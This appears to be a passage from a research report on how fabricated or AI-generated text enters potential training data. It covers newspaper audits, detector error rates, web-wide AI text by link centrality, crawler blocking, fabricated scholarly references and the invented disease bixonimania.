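The paper defines a hallucination as fluent text that is factually wrong or does not match its source, which covers ordinary errors as well as fabrications. It gives examples from four newspapers, all in articles labelled AI-generated. The LA Sentinel reported that 52% of adult women were on Medicaid, when the figure was 19%, and in 2025 it called Donald Trump a former president, a mistake that a model trained before his return to office could easily make. The Santa Fe Reporter gave the wrong expiry date for a government programme. The Advocate-Messenger,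 in an article about its own history, claimed to print five days a week, though it prints twice a week. Only the Suncoast News example involves invented words. Most of its quotations from a Board of Commissioners meeting do not appear in the transcript, and many are paraphrases inside quotation marks, like those in Ars Technica.

The paper lists fabricated quotes among the typical errors, alongside wrong statistics and dates, but does not count them. It also does not explain how the reviewers chose the articles, which claims they checked or whether they knew each article's label. Reviewers who knew an article was labeled as AI-generated may have expected errors and checked it more closely. Newspapers that publish AI drafts may also have fewer editors, so AI may not account for the whole difference. Even then, a developer could use the label to filter articles, because it only has to predict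 errors.

Russell and colleagues also ran quotations of more than 50 words through Pangram separately to test whether a person or an AI had written them. Among AI-flagged articles containing such a quotation, 76% had at least one that looked human-written, which suggests that many reporters gave a chatbot real material to work from. They did not check whether the speakers had said the words, and looking human-written is weak evidence that a quotation is accurate, since a person can also misquote someone.

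Conversely, about 3.4% of the human-labelled articles in this test contained a quotation that looked AI-written. In the study's example, the Calexico Chronicle quoted a statement about school grounds that somebody had probably drafted with AI and sent to the reporter. Press releases are a likely route for such statements. In *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, a report for Pangram's maker, Aerts (2026) found AI text in 48% of the releases on PR Newswire in June 2026. A statement drafted with AI is still a real quotation if the person quoted approved it.

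### How many faulty articles a filter would remove

We can combine the labels with the hand check to estimate how many articles in the whole collection contain an error, by multiplying each group's share of the articles by its error rate:

AI-generated: 5.24% × 41% = 2.1% of all articles

Human-written: 90.85% × 5% = 4.5% of all articles

About 4,000 AI-generated articles and 8,500 human-written ones contain errors. Deleting everything labelled AI-generated would remove roughly a third of the articles with errors (2.1 of the 6.7 percentage points). Human-written articles have a much lower error rate, but they make up most of the articles with errors because there are seventeen times as many of them as AI-generated ones.

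The hand check was small, so these figures are uncertain. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true values that fit the sample reasonably well.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of AI-generated articles | 41% | 32% to 51% |
| Error rate of human-written articles | 5% | 2.2% to 11% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 8.2 | 3.5 to 20 |
| Share of faulty articles that deletion removes | 32% | 17% to 53% |

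Most of the uncertainty comes from the error rate for human-written articles, which is based on five faulty articles in a sample of 100. The interval for that rate runs from 2.2%, which would mean about 3,700 faulty human-written articles in the collection, to 11%, which would mean about 19,000. Checking 1,000 human-written articles would narrow the interval to between 3.8% and 6.5% if the rate stayed at 5%. These intervals account only for chance in sampling, not for errors the reviewers missed.

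Nobody checked the mixed articles for errors. Deleting every AI-flagged article would remove 34% of the faulty articles if the mixed ones contain errors as rarely as human-written articles do, and 45% if they contain errors as often as AI-generated articles do.

We can learn even less about fabrications from the check, because 200 articles are too few to show whether the human-written or the AI-generated group has more of them. If none of the five faulty human-written articles contained a fabrication, the true rate among human-written articles could still be as high as about 3%, since only 100 were sampled. That would mean some 5,000 human-written articles with fabrications in the collection, more than the roughly 4,000 faulty AI-generated articles, even if every one of those contained a fabrication.

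### Errors in the labels

Max Spero and Bradley Emi, who co-wrote the paper, founded Pangram and run it as chief executive and chief technology officer, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). They have an obvious interest in a study that relies on their product. But researchers without that interest have tested the detector several times, and it does very well on human writing.

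The most relevant test of false alarms uses opinion pieces from the three national papers. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 (0.10%) published before December 2022, when ChatGPT was at most a month old. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles in the main collection would be false alarms. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found a similar rate, 0.08%, on news articles from before 2020. The two economists declare no conflict of interest, but they had only 300 human-written news articles, so their figure rests on very few mistakes. Pangram's maker reports a far lower rate for news, 0.001%. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested a newer version on 495 passages of human blogging, fiction and scientific writing and got no false alarms.

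The mixed label is less dependable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram produced far more false positives on pre-ChatGPT essays when mixed labels counted as AI. The test on old opinion pieces also counted mixed labels as AI but produced only five false positives, so the problem may be smaller in newspapers.

How much AI text the detector misses depends on how people use the AI. Jabarian and Imas had four models write news articles, and Pangram missed at most 0.33% of any model's output. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that a more recent version caught 96.7% of wholly AI-written documents. Epoch AI found that Pangram caught every passage written from a basic prompt but missed 10% when the model had examples of an author's style to imitate. Pangram misses rewritten text more often. *Large Language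 Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested it on scientific abstracts that language models had rewritten, and it labelled between 26.5% and 45.2% of them fully human, depending on the field. A reporter who asks a chatbot to rewrite a draft is doing much the same thing, although newspaper articles differ from abstracts. Some of the articles that the audit classed as human-written, possibly including some of the five faulty ones, may therefore contain AI text.

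Russell and colleagues tested GPTZero, a rival detector, on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human-written. GPTZero gave the same label to 392 of the AI-generated articles and 490 of the human-written ones. If those rates held across the whole collection, leaving aside the articles that Pangram labelled mixed, GPTZero would flag about 5.9% of all articles as AI-generated, compared with Pangram's 5.2%. The totals are close, but a filter based on GPTZero would keep about a fifth of the articles that one based on Pangram would delete.

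### Whether to delete AI-flagged news

Deleting AI-generated articles removes errors efficiently. It discards about 5% of all articles but a third of those with errors, six times as many as deleting the same number at random. Not counting mixed articles, the share with an error would fall from 7% to 5%. Developers already discard most of the web for weaker reasons, and the deleted text is easy to replace.

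However, the replacement may not cover the same subjects. The reviewers found nothing wrong in 59 of the 100 AI-generated articles, so the filter would discard about 5,800 apparently sound articles to remove 4,000 faulty ones. Extending it to all AI-flagged articles would remove nearly a third of the non-English news, most of it in Spanish, and a large share of what some small-town papers publish. Such an article may be the only report on the web about a council meeting or a school budget.

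The benefit also varies with the source. The next table estimates the largest share of each group's faulty articles that deleting all AI-flagged text could remove. It assumes that, in every group, 41% of flagged articles and 5% of the others contain errors. The hand check did not test this assumption, and the estimates are probably too high because they treat mixed articles as being as likely to contain errors as AI-generated ones.

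| Group of articles | AI-flagged | Faulty articles removed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| News at the three national papers | 0.71% | 6% |
| All articles at papers above 100,000 circulation | 1.7% | 12% |
| Opinion at the three national papers | 4.56% | 28% |
| All articles at smaller papers | 9.3% | 46% |
| Articles in languages other than English | 31% | 79% |

A common objection to the audit is that local papers dominate it. Russell and colleagues took up to 50 articles at a time from each feed, regardless of the paper's readership, so the 9.1% does not reflect what an average reader sees. It also does not reflect what a model is trained on, unless the developer gives every article equal weight. Under the reputation-based weights common in GPT-3's time, articles from the big national papers would appear most often in training. Deletion helps least with those articles, because nearly all the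 faulty ones probably carry the human-written label.

Deleting flagged articles would also miss fabrications in articles that people wrote, like the false quotations in Ars Technica. A developer could instead lower the weight of flagged articles, or check the names and quotations in them first. That would keep more of the sound local reporting but still leave the human-written articles unexamined.

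Human review before publication can miss errors introduced by AI. McClatchy, which owns 30 American newspapers, uses an AI tool to turn its reporters' stories into versions for different audiences. CJR reports that one such version in the Sacramento Bee passed the company's review even though it confused the accounts of different women who had accused a congressman of sexual assault. The tool had introduced the error into accurate reporting about real people.

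These estimates all describe the summer of 2025. AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025), the change log of the project's public dashboard, records that the team rescored the original articles with Pangram 3.3 in May 2026 and then added articles published up to 12 June. The log gives no new overall share of AI-generated articles. If that share grew from 5% to about 11% and the error rates stayed the same, AI-generated articles would account for half of the faulty articles, and deleting them would remove correspondingly more faulty articles.

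The error rates may change. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes layoffs across McClatchy's papers in September 2026. The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving fewer people to catch mistakes.

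## Five million web pages, sorted by how well linked their domains are

Newspapers make up only a small part of a general training collection. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much AI text the whole web contains. They sampled 5.1 million pages on about 506,000 domains from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They also sorted the domains by link centrality, which measures how well connected a domain is in the web's link network. Links are a rough sign of reputation, because people tend to link to sites they trust or find useful. The sorting shows how far AI text has reached the sites that a source-quality heuristic might favour.

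Visokay and colleagues used PageRank, a score that Google's founders devised for ranking search results. A domain scores highly if many other domains link to it, and a link from a high-scoring domain counts for more. The score can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on the domain. The researchers divided the domains into six tiers, grouped here into three.

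| Tiers | Share of domains | Share of pages, August 2026 | Typical sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.001% | 2.7% | WordPress.org, Wix, Yahoo, the Internet Archive |
| Three middle tiers | 1% | 26.7% | Universities, national news outlets, government bodies |
| Two lowest tiers | 99% | 70.5% | Small businesses, local organisations, personal sites |

A simple random sample would contain very few pages from the top tier. The researchers therefore included all of its roughly 900 domains, sampled the other tiers, and reweighted the results to match the whole crawl. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, because detectors are unreliable on short passages. They counted a page as containing AI text if a language model had generated it or edited what a person wrote.

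### From flagged pages to an estimate

The main detector was an open version of Pangram, the detector used in the newspaper audit. Pangram's maker gave the researchers free credits for its commercial version, but they report that the company had no say in their decisions. The open version makes far more mistakes than the commercial one, so the share of pages it flags is a poor estimate of the share that contain AI text.

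To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the open version on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. It flagged 4.5% of the pages that were entirely in English. The commercial version, run on 20,100 of the old pages, flagged only two. Neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged, which is good evidence that those 1,593 were mistakes. On collections of English text known to be AI-generated, the open version caught about 72.5%.

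Suppose that 250 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text. The detector flags 72.5% of the 250, which is 181 pages, and 4.5% of the other 750, which is 34. A researcher who sees only the total, 215 pages or 21.5%, can work back to the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

(21.5% − 4.5%) ÷ (72.5% − 4.5%) = 25%

Here the flags understate the amount of AI text. But if only 20 of the 1,000 pages contained any, the detector would flag about 59, nearly three times the true number. Uncorrected flags would therefore overstate the amount of AI text on the web in 2021 and understate it in 2026.

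The correction also matters when comparing tiers. On old English-language pages, the detector's false-alarm rate was 7.9% in the top tier and 2.7% in the lowest. Its mistakes cluster on particular sites, probably because page templates trigger them. If those rates applied to all pages in each tier, and the detector caught 72.5% of AI text in both, it would flag 15% of pages in a top tier with 11.6% AI text and 22% in a lowest tier with 27.5%. The lowest tier would then have 2.4 times the top tier's share of AI text, but only 1.4 times its share of flagged pages.

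The full statistical model makes this kind of correction separately for pages of different languages, lengths, tiers and domain endings, such as .com or .gov. It also lets the detector's accuracy change once, after 2021, because newer language models write differently from older ones. Fifteen versions of the model that included this change and a trend over time estimated that between 22.3% and 24.2% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. A version with no change in accuracy estimated 27.7% but fitted the data much worse.

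In a small pilot, the researchers let the false-alarm rate drift continuously, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. Flags can rise because there is more AI text or because there are more false alarms, and the researchers cannot tell which from the data alone. A second detector that uses a different method could have helped, but it did little better than chance on real web pages. The overall level of AI text is therefore less certain than the narrow ranges suggest. The order of the tiers is more certain, since all fifteen versions showed AI text becoming steadily more common from the top tier to the lowest.

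### How much AI text each part of the web contains

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026, up from about 2% at the end of 2021. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It reached 11.6% in the top tier and 27.5% in the bottom tier. Differences in language, page length and domain ending explain little of this gap. When the researchers gave every tier the same mix of pages, the figures were 11.1% and 26.7%.

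The two lowest tiers accounted for 79% of the growth, mainly because they contain most of the web's pages. But AI text also spread faster there, rising 24 points after December 2021, compared with 16 in the other four tiers combined.

The share of pages with AI text varies more by domain ending than by PageRank. AI text appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but only 6.1% of .edu pages and 5.8% of .gov pages. Only American government bodies can register .gov domains, and .edu is mostly reserved for American colleges. Who may register a domain seems to be a better guide to whether its pages contain AI text than the number of links, but a collection built only from .edu and .gov sites would omit nearly all news.

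In the newspaper audit, Pangram flagged articles in other languages far more often than English ones. The web as a whole shows the opposite pattern, with AI text on 32.8% of English pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. The second figure is uncertain because the detector caught only 36% of AI text in a test covering several other languages. Even so, English pages had the higher rate of AI text in every version of the model that included a trend over time.

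AI text was also about twice as common on pages of 300 words or more (30.2%) as on pages under 150 words (15.2%). Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's quality filter gave longer articles higher scores, so a similar filter could favour the kind of page where AI text is now most common.

### What a high PageRank is worth as a filter

The lowest tier contains about 2.4 times as much AI text as the top tier, so PageRank is still somewhat informative, but filtering by it discards many pages for a modest gain. In the four upper tiers together, the share of pages with AI text started near 2% and rose by 16 points, to about 18% in August 2026. A developer who kept only those tiers would discard 70% of all pages to reduce the share from 24% to 18%. Keeping only the top tier would reduce it to 11.6% but discard more than 97% of pages.

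Even the best-linked domains now contain much more AI text than the web did before chatbots. If the share across the whole web rose by a steady 8.1 points a year to reach 23.6% in August 2026, it was about 10.9% in January 2025. The best-linked domains had about that share in August 2026, roughly a year and a half later.

Visokay and colleagues did not check whether any page was true, so these figures cannot show whether well-linked sites carry fewer fabrications. The top tier includes the Financial Times, Harvard and the European Union, but most of its domains are platforms and other web infrastructure rather than what most people would call trusted sources. Yahoo is one of them, and it seems to have carried the Tom's Guide article that quoted a nonexistent art therapist. Every page takes the tier of its domain, so that article would be in the top tier. National news outlets are mostly in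 the middle tiers, so the top tier's 11.6% is not an estimate for newspapers.

Using PageRank to set weights would magnify such cases. Over all 71 snapshots, the top tier had 4.2% of the pages but 30.2% of the PageRank, while the lowest tier had 38.0% of the pages and 21.3% of the PageRank. A developer who sampled in proportion to PageRank would train on the average top-tier page about 13 times as often as on the average lowest-tier page. That is twice the advantage GPT-3's mixture gave pages linked from Reddit.

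### Selecting training data by its links

Researchers have also tested whether selecting text by link centrality makes models more capable. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares training sets under identical conditions, tried keeping only the top 20% of documents by PageRank. The resulting model scored 26.1 on the project's core tests, compared with 27.5 for a model trained without this selection and 30.2 for one trained on text selected by a quality classifier.

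The best classifier in *DataComp-LM* learned from examples of instructions with answers and from popular explanations on Reddit. It beat a classifier that learned from approved text like that used for GPT-3 by 3.5 points. The researchers also tried replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and answers from a question-and-answer site. This helped when the web text was poorly filtered, but it lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9 when the web text had already passed the best classifier, so by 2024 adding reputable collections no longer guaranteed a better model.

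In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) found some benefit from using links to select training text. Their method, WebGraphMix, uses betweenness centrality, which measures how often a site lies on the shortest chain of links between two others. Facebook, Google and YouTube score very highly, and a small performing-arts company's site scores close to zero. The researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens each, changing only how they selected the text, and tested them on 23 tasks.

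| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most central sites only | 39.4% |
| Sites ranked by a close relative of PageRank | 39.6% |
| Random sample | 39.8% |
| Most peripheral sites only | 40.0% |
| Half central, half peripheral | 41.4% |
| Quality classifier only | 42.3% |
| Half central, half peripheral, with the classifier | 43.8% |

Taking only the best-connected sites did slightly worse than choosing at random. The even mixture did better. Badoni and colleagues suggest that the two extremes complement each other, because central sites supply widely reusable patterns and peripheral ones supply specialised knowledge. This supports using a variety of sites, but not treating well-linked sites as better in themselves.

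More than half of the mixture's average advantage over a random sample also comes from three of the 23 tasks: common-sense questions, balancing brackets, and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. On Jeopardy trivia, one of the few tests of plain factual recall, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 13.0%. On another, which tests recall of facts from the Wikidata database, it rose from 58.9% to 60.2%. In models with about 400 million parameters, the best mixture gained only 0.1 points over a random sample.

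None of the 23 tasks measures how often a model repeats fabricated content from its training text as fact. The trivia and Wikidata questions come closest, but they are about real people, places and things. A useful test would use questions about invented people and events that appear in the training text, and count how often the model answers as if they were real.

The link data behind WebGraphMix date from late 2023 and early 2024, when AI text was much rarer. Half of the best mixture comes from the periphery, where AI text has since become most common. The method might therefore work less well on a crawl from 2026, and Badoni and colleagues did not test one.

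### Reputable news sites are blocking crawlers

Developers can only rank pages that a crawler has collected. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses outlets' accuracy and political leaning. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot.

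A site that blocks GPTBot can still end up in a training set through Common Crawl, which has its own crawler. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites also blocked that crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that some sites refused to serve pages to AI crawlers regardless of their robots.txt rules. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites was smaller here, with 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites refusing Anthropic's crawlers.

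Publishers have since tried to withdraw text that Common Crawl already holds. Twenty of them, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out of its archive in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, their trade body, the News/Media Alliance, calls on the archive to delete articles at a publisher's request and to prohibit the use of its collection for AI. A robots.txt file affects only future visits, but deletion would also remove news from older snapshots, which matter to anyone who wants text from before chatbots spread.

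Some evidence suggests that the source mix has already changed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) compared the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb, the open dataset from which FineWeb-Edu was filtered. Text from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as highly factual fell from 0.46% of tokens to 0.26%. The share from hyperpartisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

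In the second comparison, a site counts as hyperpartisan if the American Twitter users who shared it were overwhelmingly Democrats or overwhelmingly Republicans. The label therefore describes a site's audience, not its accuracy. Word pairs typical of the left-leaning group include "NIH" with "grants" and "Yale" with "student", so the group probably contains universities and research bodies. The 31.0% is presumably a share of the text from sites with a known audience, since hyperpartisan sites could hardly supply almost a third of the English web. It therefore cannot be compared directly with the 0.26%. The paper's discussion section gives much larger increases for hyperpartisan sites between the periods before and after 2023, 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right, and does not reconcile them with the smaller figure.

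Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the change. The timing is consistent with that explanation, and so is the difference in blocking rates between outlets, since 55.4% of highly factual outlets blocked GPTBot but only 3.7% of those with low ratings did. However, the first portion of FineWeb dates from three years before GPTBot existed, and the rest of the web has grown and changed since. Common Crawl has also changed its crawling rules to avoid link spam.

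A quality score would not have revealed the loss. The share of FineWeb text that passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose over the same years, from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. AI text may have contributed to the rise, because the classifier scores pages higher when a language model has reworded them in an encyclopedic style. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not examine whether it did.

The loss probably affects open datasets more than the largest companies. The Wall Street Journal, The Times, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. A developer without such agreements could restore reputable news to its earlier share by upweighting the articles that remain. Raising that share from 0.26% back to 0.46% would mean showing the model each article about 1.8 times as often, including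 any that quote invented people.

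## Invented references and an invented disease in the scholarly record

Developers often hand-pick scientific papers for training, as the DataComp-LM researchers did. Fabrications are also easiest to count in papers, because databases such as OpenAlex and Google Scholar list most academic publications, so a researcher can check whether a cited work exists. Nobody keeps a similar index of everything a county prosecutor has told reporters.

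### Two large audits

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review).

The researchers extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in two scholarly databases. They found no match for 4.9% of the references. Many of these pointed to non-academic sources such as news articles, or had titles the software extracted badly. Excluding the non-academic sources reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%, extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54%, and searching Google Scholar reduced it further.

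The remainder still included real works, because no database is complete. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT as ordinary error and attributed the increase since then to hallucination, without labelling individual references as invented.

| Source | Papers checked | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
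|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative, because they counted only nonexistent titles and allowed for differences in spelling and format. However, if something else made titles harder to match after 2022, their estimate would include those references too. They have some evidence against that explanation, since the arXiv fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44).

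Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published the other audit in The Lancet in May 2026. They covered 2.5 million articles in PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated January 2023 to February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Both teams found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024.

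Topaz and colleagues started with the identifiers that many references carry, either a DOI, which is a permanent code for a publication, or a number from the PubMed index. They looked up each identifier and compared the registered details with those in the reference. They counted a reference as fabricated only if the details disagreed and the title was also missing from the major databases. They then filtered out false alarms and checked results by hand.

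### Why the rates differ

Part of the difference arises because Topaz and colleagues reported a share of papers, and Zhao and colleagues a share of references. Topaz and colleagues found about 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. They checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.015% of the references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central is still about eighteen times as high, even though it describes a month half a year earlier, when fabrication was presumably rarer.

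The most likely reason for the gap is that the teams examined different sets of references. Badalova and Mayr (2026) explain in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that Topaz and colleagues verified only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had an identifier. Publishers often add identifiers by looking references up in a database, which fails when the paper does not exist. Fabricated references are therefore probably concentrated among the 28.5 million that Topaz and colleagues left out. If about 1.1% of those were fabricated, they would account for the whole gap.

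The trade publication Practical Neurology reports that Topaz and colleagues estimated how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed. Their figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure is closer to an estimate of the total, but it depends on the assumption that ordinary matching errors stayed constant.

Neither team could establish who or what had produced a particular reference. Topaz and colleagues list careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that produce and sell fake research papers) as possible causes.

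### How 17% became 0.14%

In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work. In November he replaced that result in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026), where he found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 he could check, or 0.14%.

İlter's original software read references from PDF files. When the PDF conversion dropped the space after a DOI, the software joined the DOI to the words that followed, looked up the result, and recorded the identifier as invented. It also mistook fragments of tables and captions for references. For the new audit, İlter took the reference lists from the papers' source files and never treated a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist. He then judged the 326 doubtful cases individually.

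The software had flagged 939 citations as phantoms. İlter traced 731 of them to references in the authors' files, and none of these was fabricated. The other 208 matched no reference. The software had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the 13 actual fabrications. The original figure therefore included hundreds of citations to real works and none of the 13 fabrications.

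İlter calls nine of the 13 fabrications chimeric references, meaning that they combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites the real paper Self-Refine with its correct arXiv number but an altered title and an invented list of authors, so looking up the number would seem to confirm the reference. An automated comparison of author lists exposed only two of the nine, partly because some altered titles no longer led to the real work. İlter found the others by reading the entries.

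The new figure is also uncertain. İlter gives a 95% interval of 0.08% to 0.25%, which assumes that the references are independent, but 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. Without those two papers, the rate would be about 0.02%. İlter prepared the verdicts with help from Claude, and no second person checked them. These problems leave open whether the rate is nearer 0.02% or 0.3%, but they could not raise it to the earlier 17%.

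### When a measurement is good enough

An estimate of contamination is only useful if the errors of the measuring tool are smaller than the thing it measures. Let *p* be the true share of fabricated references, *d* the share of fabrications that a tool detects, and *f* the share of real references that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are correct = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

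Let *p* be the share of references that are fabricated, *d* the share of those that a tool catches, and *f* the share of real references it wrongly flags. When *p* is small, most of the tool's flags are correct only if *f* is less than about *p* × *d*. At İlter's rate of 0.14%, even a tool that caught every fabrication would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one in 700 real references for most of its flags to be correct.

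Current tools are far from that standard. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 71 confirmed as sound and 33 as fabricated or otherwise faulty. The tool with the fewest false alarms, HalluCiteChecker, wrongly flagged 20 of the 71 sound references and caught 18 of the 33 faulty ones. RefChecker caught 32 but wrongly flagged 36. On 10,000 references with İlter's rate of fabrication, HalluCiteChecker would flag about 2,800, of which about eight would be correctly flagged. The test was small and the error rates may be lower on other papers, but they would have to fall more than a hundredfold to meet the standard.

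The two large audits handled this problem differently. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the pre-ChatGPT error rate, which can give a good estimate of the total but doesn't show which references are false. Topaz and colleagues required several signs of fabrication. Their method probably missed many papers, but it produced a list of specific ones, which a developer needs to clean a training set.

The same test applies to AI detectors. Pangram's false alarms were too rare to explain much of the newspaper audit's result. But Visokay and colleagues used a less accurate, open version of Pangram on web pages, and its false alarms could explain much of the result for 2021, when AI text was still rare.

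### From one trusted source to the next

Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. On arXiv, the papers that moderators rejected had a hallucination rate of 2.2%, much higher than the rate in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references passed moderation.

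Choosing journals by prestige helps avoid hallucinated references only at the extremes. Zhao and colleagues ranked PubMed Central journals by scientific impact and found markedly fewer hallucinated references in the top tenth and markedly more in the bottom tenth. In between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend. Editors can make the same mistakes as authors. An item in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial that the editors of a higher education journal helped write. At least nine of its 31 references did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors.

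Removing whole papers would be wasteful, because most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of PubMed Central papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.018 points. A developer could remove only the reference lists, but the sentences that rely on the invented papers would remain.

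Invented references can also come to look real once they are indexed or copied. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. Their own check counted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so it would have missed an invented reference that enough authors had copied. Topaz told Columbia Nursing that some of the fake citations he found already appear in other papers and in systematic reviews, which doctors use to choose treatments. When his team did the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

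Many invented references also name real people. Zhao and colleagues matched some of the supposed authors to real scientists, who had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references. A model trained on such references could learn to attribute nonexistent papers to well-known researchers, much as it could learn false quotations from a newspaper.

### The invention of bixonimania

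Audits that count references to nonexistent papers would miss a real document about an invented disease. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested such a case. To show her students how information enters language models, she and her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid discolouration supposedly caused by blue light from screens.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
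| 16 March 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania on Medium |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint |
| April 2024 | Chatbots describe the disease as real |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal Cureus publishes a paper that mentions the disease |
| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

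The team made the preprints easy for a human reader to recognise as false. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on fifty "made-up individuals" and thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery" for funding. It gives the wavelengths of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. It sorts the participants into skin types with letters up to Z, using a scale that has only six numbered types. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The suffix in "bixonimania" is also wrong, because doctors use "mania" for psychiatric conditions.

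In other respects the preprint looks like an ordinary paper, with an abstract, methods, *p*-values and a section on limitations. Quality classifiers that respond mainly to style and structure would probably have given it a high score.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on Nature's report, gives examples of the chatbots' answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some questions named the disease, and others described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

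In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the chatbots first proposed conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested the invented disease, bixonimania, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of screens.

### How the disease reached a medical journal

Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients at a hospital in India who had dark circles around the eyes, a real condition known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM). Their paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, was published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* and reported that patients with more severe cases spent more time looking at screens. In discussing that result, the three dermatologists wrote that "Bixonimania is an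 emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint.

Nothing suggests that the three doctors invented their patients or measurements, and the false sentence is a small part of a long article. But it put a disease from a site that accepts papers without peer review into a journal that a pipeline might well treat as reliable. Someone who read only that sentence would see three doctors state the claim as fact and cite a reference. The absurd funding and made-up participants might have warned that reader, but they appeared only in the preprint.

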